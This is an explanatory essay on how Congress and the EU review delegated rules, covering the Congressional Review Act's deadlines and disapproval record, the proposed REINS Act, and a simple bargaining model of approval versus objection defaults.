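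Until 1988 the wait was 90 days, yet Congress intervened quite often. In 1973 it suspended the Court's proposed rules of evidence, and in 1975 it enacted its own version. It has since required its own approval for any rule on evidentiary privilege. It also delayed or rewrote changes to criminal procedure in 1974–75 and 1977, and to the rules for prisoners' habeas corpus petitions in 1976. In 1982 it postponed a change to the rules for serving lawsuits, then wrote a replacement.

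Congress seems not to have blocked a court rule since a 1988 law lengthened the wait. That law also opened the drafting committees' meetings to the public, so people who dislike a proposal now have a better chance of changing it before it reaches Congress. The lack of later objections therefore doesn't prove that nobody is paying attention.

Still, objectors need more than attention to stop a rule, as two examples show. In 1993 the Court proposed requiring parties to a lawsuit to hand over certain information without waiting for the other side to ask. Opponents persuaded the House to pass a bill removing the requirement, but the Senate adjourned without acting, and the rule took effect on 1 December. In 2016 the Court proposed letting judges authorise searches of computers outside their own districts when a suspect had concealed the computers' location. On 30 November, Senator Ron Wyden and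 a few colleagues tried to delay the rule, but they didn't get the unanimous consent they needed for a quick vote, and it took effect the next day.

Sentencing guidelines work in nearly the same way. The US Sentencing Commission, an agency within the judicial branch, recommends ranges of punishment to federal judges. Under 28 U.S.C. 994(p), it must send amendments to Congress, with its reasons, by 1 May. They take effect at least 180 days later, and no later than 1 November, unless Congress modifies or disapproves them by law.

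The Commission has made more than 800 numbered amendments since 1987, and Congress has used this power to reject amendments once, in 1995. At the time, five grams of crack cocaine brought the same minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder. The Commission proposed an amendment to the guidelines that would treat equal weights of the two drugs the same. Congress passed a law rejecting it and a separate amendment on money laundering. President Clinton signed the law on 30 October, two days before the amendments would have taken effect.

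The President had no need to defend the Commission's amendments because, unlike most agency rules, they were not his administration's policy. This difference greatly affects whether Congress can stop a rule.

### The three clocks of the Congressional Review Act

The Act extends report-and-wait to most agency rules and sets three 60-day periods, which count days differently. An older Congressional Research Service guide gives an example in which both houses meet five days a week except during one two-week recess.

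| Period | Which days count | When it ends in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a major rule can take effect | Every calendar day | Day 60 |
| Time to introduce a resolution against the rule | All days except those in a recess of more than three days | Day 76 |
| Time for the Senate to use the fast-track procedure | Only days on which the Senate meets | Day 96 |

A major rule can therefore be in force for five weeks while the Senate can still use its fast track. Non-major rules may take effect even earlier.

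The fast track matters because most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, while a disapproval resolution needs a simple majority. If a committee hasn't acted on the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can force it out by petition. Floor debate can't exceed ten hours, and senators can't offer amendments. A minority can therefore get a vote, which an opposition can't count on in the British House of Commons. In June 2026, Democrats used the Act against a Justice Department rule on immigration appeals and lost (Bublé, 2026, *Senate Rejects Bid To Block Fast-Track Immigration Appeals*). The U.S. House has no special procedure, but its leadership can bring up a resolution whenever it has the votes.

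If the President vetoes a resolution while a major rule is still waiting to take effect, the wait continues for 30 more session days. If either house votes a resolution down, the wait ends at once, so someone who forces a vote and loses can bring the rule into effect sooner than if they had done nothing.

Agencies often fail to observe the wait. *Congressional Review Act* (2026), by Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025, about a quarter, had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day period. One difficulty is that the period doesn't start until the rule has appeared in the Federal Register and both houses have received paper copies. Agencies face few consequences for these failures because the Act bars courts from reviewing any action or omission under it. *The Congressional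 Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that courts have generally refused to hear complaints that an agency broke the Act's requirements.

### 43 disapprovals in thirty years

Congress had overturned 20 rules by the end of 2024 and overturned 22 more in 2025, according to *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, a list from the online political encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. Another disapproval followed on 27 April 2026 and was the first entry on the list in GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* that August. The total appears to have stayed at 43 into the autumn. On 25 October, Senator Chuck Grassley put the number of overturned Biden-era rules at 23, according to Twitchy's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Counts Biden Era Regulations Overturned* (2026), which matches the 22 from 2025 plus the one from April.

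| President | Disapprovals signed | Disapprovals vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, from 1996 | 0 | 0 |
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Trump, second term | 23 by October 2026 | 0 by December 2025 |

Congress overrode none of the 17 vetoes. The veto from Trump's first term protected his own Education Department's rule on forgiving the loans of students whose colleges had defrauded them.

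Agencies submitted about 48,000 rules between 1996 and March 2008, according to a Congressional Research Service count, and Congress overturned one of them. If agencies have submitted around 3,000 a year since then, the total would now be a little over 100,000, and Congress would have stopped about one in 2,400. The British Parliament has stopped a similar share of the instruments it could have rejected, between one in 2,700 and one in 4,000.

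Objection looks more common when only major rules are counted, but it is still unusual. Even if all 23 of the overturned Biden-era actions had been major rules, they would be 5% of the 462 major rules. The true share is lower because the 23 include land-use plans and other actions that agencies never submitted as rules while Biden was in office.

Of the 43 disapprovals, 41 became law in four calendar years: one in 2001, 15 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. In each of those years, a new President had just replaced one from the other party, and his party controlled both houses. The other two disapprovals became law in May 2018 and April 2026.

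If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in a session, the Act treats the rule as though it had arrived on the 15th day of the next session, which gives Congress a new period to object. Lawyers call this provision the lookback. Because of it, a rule that agencies finish in a President's last months in office can come before a new President and a Congress who both dislike it.

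Nineteen of the first 20 disapprovals reversed the previous administration's rules. Mondaq's *The Congressional Review Act*, a legal commentary from late 2024, describes all 20 this way, but one overturned a rule protecting bank customers' right to join class-action lawsuits, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in July 2017, six months after Trump took office. An Obama appointee still ran the bureau, so Trump had no reason to defend the rule and signed the disapproval that November. Congress does not appear to have ever overturned a rule that the sitting President wanted to keep.

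The Act has almost never stopped a rule issued by the sitting administration. A new government can use it to remove some of the last one's rules without the slow process of writing replacements. A disapproval also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule, although Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*, reports that a full federal appeals court will reconsider how far that bar reaches.

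The threat of disapproval may still have some effect before a rule is final. An agency that expects its party to lose the next election has a good reason to finish important rules before the lookback begins. Agencies may also write rules that Congress would like better, but the count of disapprovals can't show how often they do.

### Restarting the clock

An objection window protects the rule-writer only after it has closed. Under the Congressional Review Act, the window does not open until the agency submits the rule to Congress. The Act covers guidance documents and policy statements as well as formal regulations, but many agency actions never reach Congress because nobody thinks of them as rules. *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, explains that the window never closes for an action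 the agency never submitted, because it never opened.

Members of Congress have found two ways to open the review period years later for an action the agency never submitted. They can ask GAO whether the action was a rule, and if GAO says it was, Congress treats that opinion as the missing submission. A new administration can also submit its predecessor's action.

Congress first used the GAO route against federal land plans in 2025. The Interior Department had never regarded its resource management plans as rules. These plans take years of consultation to write and set how a region's public land may be used, from grazing to coal mining, for years at a time. GAO decided that four of them, covering land in Montana, North Dakota, Alaska and Wyoming, were rules, and Congress disapproved all four. Hart-Curran notes that this has left people unsure of the legal effect of other plans that Congress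 has never received.

The disapproval of April 2026 overturned an older order. In January 2023 the Interior Department had closed about 225,000 acres near Minnesota's Boundary Waters, a wilderness of lakes and forest, to new mining leases for 20 years. Supporters of repeal argued that the order still qualified for disapproval because Congress did not formally receive it until Trump was back in office, according to Newsmax's *Senate Clears Path for Mining in Minnesota* (2026). FOX 9's *Boundary Waters mining ban ends after Trump approves rolled back protections* reports that the House voted for repeal 214 to 208, the Senate did so 50 to 49, and Trump signed it. A mining company deciding where to invest in 2024 would have had little reason to think that the 60-day window was still open.

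Congress has used the fast track even when GAO disagreed. California can set vehicle emissions standards stricter than federal ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. In February 2025 the EPA submitted to Congress three waivers that it had granted under Biden. GAO concluded that they were not rules, and the Senate Parliamentarian, the chamber's neutral adviser on procedure, agreed that the fast track did not apply. The Senate used it anyway, and the disapprovals became law. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the EPA over its move to expose California waivers to disapproval (Goldberg, *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*, 2026). Three months later the Senate voted 51 to 48 to take up a resolution against another waiver, covering pollution from ships at berth (Incumbent, *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209*, 2026).

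The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this expanded use violates the law and threatens countless settled agency actions. Supporters can answer that agencies caused the problem by not submitting what the Act required. That answer has some merit for the land plans, since GAO found that they met the definition of a rule. It is much weaker for the waivers, because the EPA had followed an earlier GAO opinion in not submitting them.

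The GW Regulatory Studies Center advises agencies to submit guidance and land orders when they issue them, so that Congress's review window opens and then closes. This is sensible for the agencies, but Congress would receive many more documents and leave most of them unread.

The Midnight Rules Relief Act would make objections quicker by letting Congress reject several rules from the last year of a President's term in a single resolution. Each rule now needs its own resolution. A Senate committee approved the bill by seven votes to three on 6 August 2026, according to the clerk's record, *Business Meeting on August 6, 2026* (Kilbride, 2026). At up to ten hours of Senate debate each, the 22 disapprovals of 2025 could have taken 220 hours. Bundling would save most of that time, but it would also remove much of the reason to consider each rule separately. A senator who objected to nine rules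 in a bundle and liked the tenth would have to vote to reject all ten or none.

### After the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will need only a simple majority to pass resolutions disapproving the Trump administration's rules, including rules from late 2026 that the lookback reopens. But they are very unlikely to turn many of these resolutions into law, because overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. The most likely outcome resembles 2023 and 2024, when Biden vetoed 11 resolutions and all the rules survived.

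The change also ends the method Republicans have been using to target old Biden-era actions, which may be why the Senate took up so many disapprovals that December. According to Newsroom America's *Senate Floor Today* (2026), one disapproval listed for 3 December instead targeted a rule that rescinds the definition of "harm" to endangered species. The next good opportunity for large numbers of reversals will come in 2029, if the presidency changes party and the new President's party holds both houses. By then, every Trump-era action that agencies failed to submit could be open to objection, as the Minnesota land order was.

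### The European Union's version

The European Union uses an objection window, and no president can veto an objection. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts through delegated acts. A delegated act can enter into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a period set by the parent law. The period is usually two months and can be extended by two more. Either body can also revoke the Commission's delegated power if the parent law allows it.

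The Commission cannot veto an objection. Either the Parliament or the Council can stop the act alone, as one house of Congress could before Chadha, but the threshold is high. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs at least 72% of the member states (20 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

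The European Parliament and the Council objected to delegated acts at least six times between 2014 and 2019. The Parliament rejected acts on the labelling of nanomaterials in food (2014), baby food (2016), the information that sellers must give to small investors (2016) and a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering (2017). In 2019 the Council rejected another such list and a rule on how vehicles communicate with each other. The Commission adopts roughly a hundred delegated acts a year, so six objections in six years is about one for every hundred acts. There may have been other objections, which would make the rate higher.

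Even on that count, the EU's reviewers stopped delegated acts more than twenty times as often as Congress has stopped agency rules. Part of the gap may exist because many American rules are too routine to interest anybody. But an objector in the EU also needs far less support from other institutions. The Parliament rejected the rules on investor information by 602 votes to 4, without needing the Council or the Commission to agree. The Commission wrote a revised version, which passed the following year.

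## What would the REINS Act change?

The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would reverse the American default for major rules. A major rule now takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. Under the bill, it would take effect only if both houses approved it and the President signed the approval. Smaller rules would still take effect unless Congress objected. The House of Representatives has passed versions of the bill five times since 2011, but the Senate has never passed one.

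The REINS Act would matter most to a President whose opponents control at least one house. His veto now protects his agencies' rules, because Congress rarely has the two-thirds majorities needed to override it. If major rules needed approval, either house could stop one by voting no, and he would have nothing to veto.

### An idea from 1984

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in Chadha in 1983. The next year Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, published an article on how Congress might lawfully regain much the same control. He suggested that Congress could require a confirming law before an agency's action took effect, and change its own procedures so that each confirming bill got a quick vote.

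Members of Congress were already considering similar ideas. *JGR/Legislative Veto*, a Reagan Library folder from the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, describes two rival proposals. Senators Carl Levin and David Boren wanted to delay rules to give Congress a chance to pass a law against them. Senator Chuck Grassley and Congressman Trent Lott wanted to require an approving law for major rules and use a procedure like Levin and Boren's for the rest.

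Christopher DeMuth ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews agency rules. In draft testimony, he thought a disapproval procedure would change little, since Congress can always override a rule by passing a law, but an approval requirement would change a great deal. He warned that requiring approval for every rule would swamp Congress with "thousands of minute decisions", which is why Grassley and Lott limited their requirement to major rules.

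DeMuth also pointed out that Congress had seldom used the legislative veto. In fifty years it had cancelled 35 agency actions, 66 presidential delays in spending and 24 plans to reorganise agencies. When Congress strongly disliked a rule, it was more likely to pass a law, as it did to undo a ban on saccharin and a requirement that cars not start until people fastened their seat belts. Some people concluded that Congress needed no new procedure.

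In 1996 Congress chose disapproval when it passed the Congressional Review Act. Representative Geoff Davis of Kentucky revived the approval requirement in 2009 with the first REINS bill. Grassley has supported the idea for four decades and is a sponsor of the 2025 Senate version, according to GovInfo's official record of its introduction, *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (2025).

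### A major rule, step by step

The last version to pass the House was H.R. 277. The Congressional Record's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2023* (2023) contains its text and the debate on it. Suppose this bill were law and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a rule limiting arsenic in factory smoke, with an annual economic effect of $300 million.

The EPA publishes a list of the data and studies behind the rule. It then sends both houses of Congress and the Comptroller General a report with the rule, a short explanation, a proposed start date and its reasons for classifying the rule as major. The Comptroller General has 15 days to tell the relevant committees whether the EPA followed the required procedure and whether the rule puts new limits on private business.

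The majority leader of each house must then introduce a joint resolution approving the rule, even if he or she opposes it. The bill fixes the resolution's wording and forbids amendments, so a member who wants a looser arsenic limit can only vote for or against the one in the rule. Each house follows its own timetable.

| Step | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader introduces the resolution | Within 3 legislative days | Within 3 session days |
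| Committee loses control of it | After 15 legislative days | After 15 session days |
| Floor vote | By the third Thursday set aside for it | Within 15 more session days |
| Longest debate | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Approval must be law | Within 70 legislative days | Within 70 session days |

Legislative and session days are roughly the days when the chamber meets. The Senate's limit on debate prevents a filibuster, so the arsenic rule needs only a simple majority there instead of the usual 60 votes. In the House, the Speaker can let a supporter bring up a resolution on the second and fourth Thursdays of each month.

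If Congress met five days a week without a break, the 70 days would end on calendar day 96, or on day 110 with a two-week recess. Major rules now normally cannot take effect for 60 days. If a house has not voted by the last day, the bill requires it to vote that day. The approval must also become law by the end of that day, so the President might have only a few hours to sign it.

Either house could avoid the promised vote. The bill describes the timetable as part of each house's own rules, which that house may change at any time, and bars courts from reviewing a failure to act. If a majority leader never introduced the resolution, the EPA would probably have no remedy, and the deadline for approving the arsenic rule would pass.

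If the approval has not become law by the deadline, the rule does not take effect. Neither house can use the fast track for the same rule again until the next Congress, which could be well over a year away. Supporters could try to pass an ordinary law, but that would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. The agency would, however, be freer to try again than it is after a disapproval today, because the bill drops the Congressional Review Act's ban on substantially similar rules. The EPA, for example, could presumably come back with a revised arsenic limit.

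The bill keeps the lookback for rules that reach Congress near the end of a session. If an election brought in a Congress and a President who disliked the arsenic rule, they could withhold approval, whereas today they would have to pass a law to remove it.

### The emergency exception

The President can put a major rule into effect by executive order for a single period of 90 days. He must find that the rule is necessary to respond to an emergency, such as an imminent threat to health or safety, to enforce criminal law or to protect national security. Rules issued under laws that carry out trade agreements also qualify. Meanwhile, Congress considers the rule in the usual way.

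The emergency exception may be too short. It lasts 90 calendar days, while Congress has 70 days to approve a rule, counting only days when it meets, so the exception could expire first even if Congress took no recess. In an epidemic, a rule requiring masks in hospitals could lapse on day 90 and return on day 96, when Congress approved it. Congress could avoid this by voting early, but the bill does not require it to. In Britain, a made affirmative instrument can also lapse if Parliament does not approve it in time, but the government can usually arrange the vote before then.

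### What counts as major

The head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a post DeMuth once held, would decide which rules are major. A rule is major if it is likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, cause a major increase in costs or prices, or significantly harm competition, jobs, investment or innovation. The last two tests have no dollar threshold and leave a lot to judgment.

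That official works for the President, who may not want a difficult vote in Congress. An opponent of the arsenic rule could complain that the office had wrongly classified it as minor, but the bill bars courts from reviewing findings made under the bill. Courts can still decide whether an agency has met the requirements for a rule to take effect, and it's unclear which provision would control if someone sued over a classification. Agencies could also try to split a large rule into several small ones. The bill requires them to list related actions and add up the economic effects, so Congress might notice the split.

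The $100 million threshold dates from the early 1980s. Prices have roughly tripled since DeMuth's testimony, so the threshold now covers rules that are much smaller in real terms. In 2023, Representative Andy Biggs proposed cutting it to $50 million.

Non-major rules would stay under nearly the present system, with the same objection window and a similar fast track in the Senate. The bill exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy and lets agencies choose when rules on hunting, fishing and camping take effect.

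The broader Senate bill of 2025 would also require congressional approval for agency guidance with an economic effect of $100 million or more, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Rand Paul Introduce Legislation Limiting Power* (2025), from Senator Britt's office. People could sue to stop an agency from enforcing a major rule that Congress had not approved. Courts have mostly refused to hear complaints under the Congressional Review Act, so this would give businesses a remedy they largely lack now.

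### Five votes in the House

The House has passed the bill only under Republican majorities.

| Date | Bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2011 | H.R. 10 | 241–184 |
| 2 August 2013 | H.R. 367 | 232–183 |
| 28 July 2015 | H.R. 427 | 243–165 |
| 5 January 2017 | H.R. 26 | 237–187 |
| 14 June 2023 | H.R. 277 | 221–210 |

A Democrat was President on all five dates, so part of the bill's appeal is probably that it would restrict Democratic administrations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bill voted on in 2017 would mainly have restricted Donald Trump, who took office two weeks later.

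The obstacle has been the Senate, where the bill would need 60 votes. In 2025 Republicans tried to avoid that requirement by putting REINS provisions into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which could pass the Senate by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd rule lets senators have provisions struck from such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental.

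The House Judiciary Committee's draft went well beyond earlier versions of REINS. According to Ballotpedia's *Administrative state policies in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill*, it would have required congressional approval for new major rules within 60 days. Agencies would also have had to submit at least a fifth of their existing rules to Congress each year, and any rule that Congress had not approved would have expired after five years. The draft also told the Comptroller General to find out how many rules were in force, which suggests that its drafters were prepared to let all of them expire without knowing how many there were.

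The House removed these provisions before it passed the budget bill on 22 May 2025. Senator Mike Lee then tried a narrower version aimed mainly at rules that raise revenue, according to Deseret News (2025). He redrafted it repeatedly, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled against it, and it came out of the bill on 22 June. Davidson (2025) reports in *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* that Lee was the only senator pushing for it. Even Rand Paul, the chief sponsor of the separate Senate bill, had left REINS out of his committee's part of the package because he thought it was policy that did not belong in a budget measure. In July, House appropriators put related language into a spending bill for fiscal 2026.

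The separate bills have hardly moved. Representative Kat Cammack introduced H.R. 142 on 3 January 2025, and Paul introduced S. 485 on 6 February 2025. Both were still in committee on 18 July 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup (*Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025*, 2025). H.R. 6971, introduced on 7 January 2026, would require Congress to approve major executive orders as well as major rules. The House referred it to four committees, and Congress Docket's *H.R. 6971* (2026) showed no further action in June 2026. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

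Nearly all House Democrats voted against REINS in 2023, but under a Republican President it would help a Democratic majority in either house block major rules. Overturning a rule the President supports now takes two-thirds of each house. Under REINS, a simple majority in one house could stop any new major rule.

### Could Congress handle the work?

DeMuth's office reviewed 40 to 50 major final rules a year in the early 1980s, and he guessed independent agencies might add a dozen. Congress was then passing about 200 laws in the first year of each two-year term and 400 in the second. He estimated approval resolutions and an unknown number of disapprovals could increase Congress's legislative business by 10% to more than 25%. He also thought Congress might spend less time on new laws and more on how agencies applied old ones, so its total business might not grow.

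There are more major rules now. The Government Accountability Office counted 462 between January 2021 and January 2025, or about 115 a year. If debate on each one ran to its limit, the Senate would spend about 230 hours a year on approvals, or 29 eight-hour days, and the House would spend 115 hours. If the House used all 24 available Thursdays, it would have to deal with about five rules on each.

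These are upper limits, because members can agree to stop early, and many major rules are fairly routine, such as the yearly updates to what Medicare pays hospitals. Congress already spends time on objections, and the disapprovals of 2025 could have taken almost as much Senate time as a full year of approvals under REINS. The British Parliament handles a similar number of affirmative instruments each year.

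Congress could therefore probably find the floor time, but reading the rules properly would be harder. Britain manages its load partly by keeping debates short and sending most of them to small committees. Congress would have more time for each rule than Britain does, but a senator with 115 long, technical documents to consider each year would still have to rely on staff, party leaders or lobbyists for most of them.

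### Is it a one-house veto?

In Chadha, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law. The law professors Jonathan Adler and Jonathan Siegel think REINS satisfies this requirement, because a major rule would take effect only after both houses and the President had agreed to it. Britt's office makes the same argument for the Senate bill. Another law professor, Ronald Levin, thinks the bill amounts to a one-house veto, since the House alone could block the arsenic rule by voting no, whatever the Senate and the President wanted.

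In 1984, DeMuth described the Grassley–Lott proposal as "closer to a one-House simple majority veto" than its rival. According to Roberts, DeMuth was then trying to win the administration's support for that approach, so he evidently didn't think the resemblance ruled it out.

Defenders can reply that one house can block any bill, because the Constitution requires both to agree. The important question is whether a no vote changes anyone's rights. The executive had already suspended Chadha's deportation when the House voted against him, and the vote took that protection away. A factory owner would have no duty under the arsenic rule until Congress approved it, so a no vote would leave the owner's rights as they were.

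Critics have a good answer when an existing law already requires the EPA to limit arsenic. Both houses and a President agreed to that law, and under REINS one house could stop the EPA from carrying it out. Defenders can reply that Congress need not let agencies make binding rules at all, so it can allow them only to propose major ones. This is a better reply than saying that REINS would itself be a law amending the earlier one. That point is not enough by itself, since the statutes containing legislative vetoes were laws too, and the Court still struck down the vetoes.

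Adler and Siegel seem to have the stronger legal case. In Chadha, the Court objected to one house changing rights without a law, and REINS avoids that. But Levin is right about the practical effect. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that older statutes requiring Congress to approve executive actions were not strictly vetoes, but still let Congress prevent actions it disliked.

The REINS Act could also change whom agencies answer to. DeMuth worried that officials would start balancing the wishes of Congress against those of the President, who is supposed to direct them. They already do this because Congress controls their budgets, but they would have to do it more if every major rule needed a majority in both houses.

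Congress's approval would not protect a rule from later challenges in court. DeMuth had asked whether judges should treat an approved rule like a law, which they could overturn only on constitutional grounds. Under H.R. 277, they would not. A factory owner could still argue that the EPA had ignored evidence or exceeded its powers, and the court could not count Congress's approval in the rule's favour.

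### Accountability and blocked rules

The case for REINS rests mainly on accountability. In the 2023 debate, Biggs said he would rather vote more often than leave law-making to unelected agency heads. DeMuth had put the argument better in 1984, when he observed that any legislator can favour clean air, but voters learn much more from a vote on a specific limit for a specific pollutant. Today a member of Congress can vote for a broad environmental law and complain about the arsenic limit that follows without ever having to vote on it.

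Jerrold Nadler, who led the opposition in that debate, replied that members don't know how many parts per billion of arsenic are safe. A Democrat made the same point in June 2026, when the Michigan House passed a state version of REINS, telling her colleagues that none of them was an expert on wastewater runoff from farms (WEMU, *Michigan House passes bills to increase lawmakers' oversight of state departments*, 2026). This objection is weaker than it sounds, because members would be judging a limit that experts had already chosen, with the evidence in front of them, and legislators routinely vote on technical questions. The more serious problem is that members could reject a well-supported limit without giving a reason, while an agency that ignored the evidence would risk losing in court.

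REINS might also affect how carefully Congress writes laws. According to H.R. 277's statement of purpose, requiring a vote will lead to "more carefully drafted and detailed legislation". Roberts's reasoning in 1984 suggests the opposite. He expected Congress to delegate power more carefully after Chadha because it would no longer get a "second bite" at what agencies did with that power. DeMuth called such hopes vain because he thought the real problem was that Congress was trying to regulate too much. If Roberts was right, REINS would make vague laws more tempting by restoring the second bite. Nobody has good evidence on this for Congress, which has never tried a general approval requirement.

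Opponents also warn of delay. Nadler said the bill would grind federal rulemaking to a halt, and noted that a small group of Republicans had stalled House business only the week before. The bill's timetable partly addresses this concern, because a committee that failed to act on a resolution would lose control of it after 15 legislative or session days. But the majority leader would still have to introduce the resolution. If both houses kept to the timetable, an approved rule might take effect only a month or two later than it does now. The greater harm would come from rules that never took effect. If one house rejected the arsenic limit, people living near the factories would keep breathing arsenic, and the emergency exception would protect them for 90 days at most.

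Lobbyists would get another chance too. A company that had failed to persuade the EPA could lobby whichever house looked easier to win, while supporters of the rule would need both houses and the President. DeMuth partly addressed this in his testimony, saying that organised groups already crowd into agency proceedings and often want things that go against the general interest. Voters might find a vote in Congress easier to follow than a long exchange of technical comments at an agency. Even so, the bill would clearly help anyone who wanted to stop a rule.

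The REINS Act would also give the President some control over Congress's agenda. DeMuth noted that the President could decide, several times a year, when members had to take a public position on something they would rather avoid. A President who expected to lose the vote might submit a popular safety rule just before an election to make his opponents vote against it.

### Rules that repeal other rules

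Agencies normally have to make a new rule to repeal an old one. H.R. 277 has no general exception for repeals, and its $100 million test covers any effect on the economy, whether a cost or a saving. If a new administration wanted to abolish the arsenic limit, saving factories $300 million a year, the repeal would seem to need approval from both houses. This version of REINS would make major rules harder to add and equally hard to remove, which could hinder a President elected on a promise to deregulate.

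Britt's office says the 2025 Senate bill would let agencies withdraw "costly or burdensome rules" without Congress's approval. Supporters can argue that a repeal creates no new obligations, so there is nothing for Congress to approve. That argument holds up reasonably well when the agency chose to make the original rule, but it is weak when Congress ordered the agency to act, because the repeal may then depart further from the law than the rule did. The argument also does not account for the people the rule protected.

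The exemption would favour deregulation over time. One administration could withdraw the arsenic limit without a vote in Congress, and the next could restore it only if both houses agreed.

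## Who gets their way under each default when the reviewers disagree?

Under an objection window, an agency can usually get the rule it wants if it has the support of one reviewer whose agreement is needed to block it. Under an approval-required default, the reviewer who likes the change least determines how far the agency can go. Both results follow from a simple bargaining model, which also shows when the default makes no difference.

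### The arsenic limit on a line

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one side writes the proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. Delegated rules work in much the same way, since reviewers usually can't amend them.

Suppose the EPA wants to tighten its limit on arsenic in factory smoke. The old limit is 0 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. The House's favourite limit is 4, the Senate's is 6, and the President and the EPA both want 10. Each house's favourite is that of its middle member, whose side wins any majority vote between two limits. Everyone prefers whichever limit is closer to their own favourite, and accepts the new one if the two are equally close. The example ignores Congress's power to override a veto.

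If the new limit needs approval, the EPA has to satisfy both houses and the President. The House's favourite limit is 4 away from the old one, so it will accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 away from its favourite. Likewise, the Senate will accept up to 12 and the President up to 20. The House would refuse 10, so the EPA proposes 8 and gets it. In general, if the old rule is at q, a reviewer with a higher favourite, r, will accept anything from q up to 2r − q. The agency can go no higher than the lowest of the reviewers' figures.

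If the new limit stands unless Congress objects, it falls only if the House, the Senate and the President all prefer 0. The EPA can therefore issue 10. The House would rather go back to 0, but the Senate won't object, because 10 is 4 away from its preferred limit and 0 is 6 away.

If Congress had written the limit into an Act, it would probably have settled on a number between 4 and 6. The President would have signed the Act, because he prefers 5 over 0. Under an approval requirement, the EPA still gets 8 because it writes the proposal, so the requirement gives Congress back only part of the control it delegated.

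### How the President's veto protects a rule

In this example the President doesn't need to veto anything, because the Senate won't vote against the rule. Suppose an election moves the Senate to 4. Both houses now prefer 0 over 10 and pass a joint resolution against the rule, but the President vetoes it and the limit stays at 10. The table adds the two kinds of legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

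| How Congress controls the rule | What the EPA gets with the Senate at 6 | What it gets with the Senate at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both houses and the President must approve it | 8 | 8 |
| Either house can cancel it alone | 8 | 8 |
| The two houses can cancel it together, with no presidential veto | 10 | 8 |
| The two houses can cancel it together, subject to the President's veto | 10 | 10 |

The number of people who must agree to stop a rule matters as much as the default. For example, if both houses always act, the EPA gets its way exactly as much whether either house can cancel a rule alone or both must approve it. This supports Ronald Levin's view that the REINS Act would work like a one-house veto, at least in its effects.

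Congress has occasionally used a compromise that the Congressional Research Service calls the "one-and-a-half house veto". Either house can cancel an action if the other does nothing. The House could then cancel the arsenic limit if the Senate did nothing, but a Senate at 6 could save the limit by voting for it.

Now suppose the Senate is still at 4 and a new President at −2 wants a looser limit than the original one. Everyone who has to agree prefers 0 to 10, so they overturn the previous administration's rule. A new President alone would not be enough, because a Senate at 6 would prefer 10 and keep the rule. Nearly all disapprovals under the Congressional Review Act happened this way.

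The new President's EPA will probably want −2 as well. With an objection window, it can issue that limit and rely on his veto, so the limit moves 12 points, from 10 to −2. If every change had needed approval, including repeals, the old administration would have got 8. The new one could then loosen the limit only to 0, because both houses prefer 8 to anything looser than 0. That 8-point swing is still large, but a factory owner deciding whether to buy filters would probably prefer it to 12.

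The Congressional Research Service reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It expects approval procedures to produce results closer to what Congress wants, because a President is unlikely to veto the approval of his own administration's proposal. It says disapproval can still work if the President doesn't want to protect a predecessor's rule or the decision of a body he doesn't control, such as the Sentencing Commission. Disapproval can also work if he supports the rule but decides that a veto would do him too much political harm, or if Congress has enough votes to override him.

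In the example, a member prefers a limit of 0 over a limit of 10 if their favourite limit is below 5, so overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house to have favourites below 5. To protect the rule, the President needs only a little over a third of one house to have favourites of 5 or above.

### A single reviewer

Suppose instead that the House is the only reviewer, and that it reads every rule and always votes. The EPA then sets the limit at 8 under either default. If the limit needs approval, the EPA proposes 8 and the House accepts. If the limit stands unless the House objects, the EPA issues 8 because the House would cancel anything higher.

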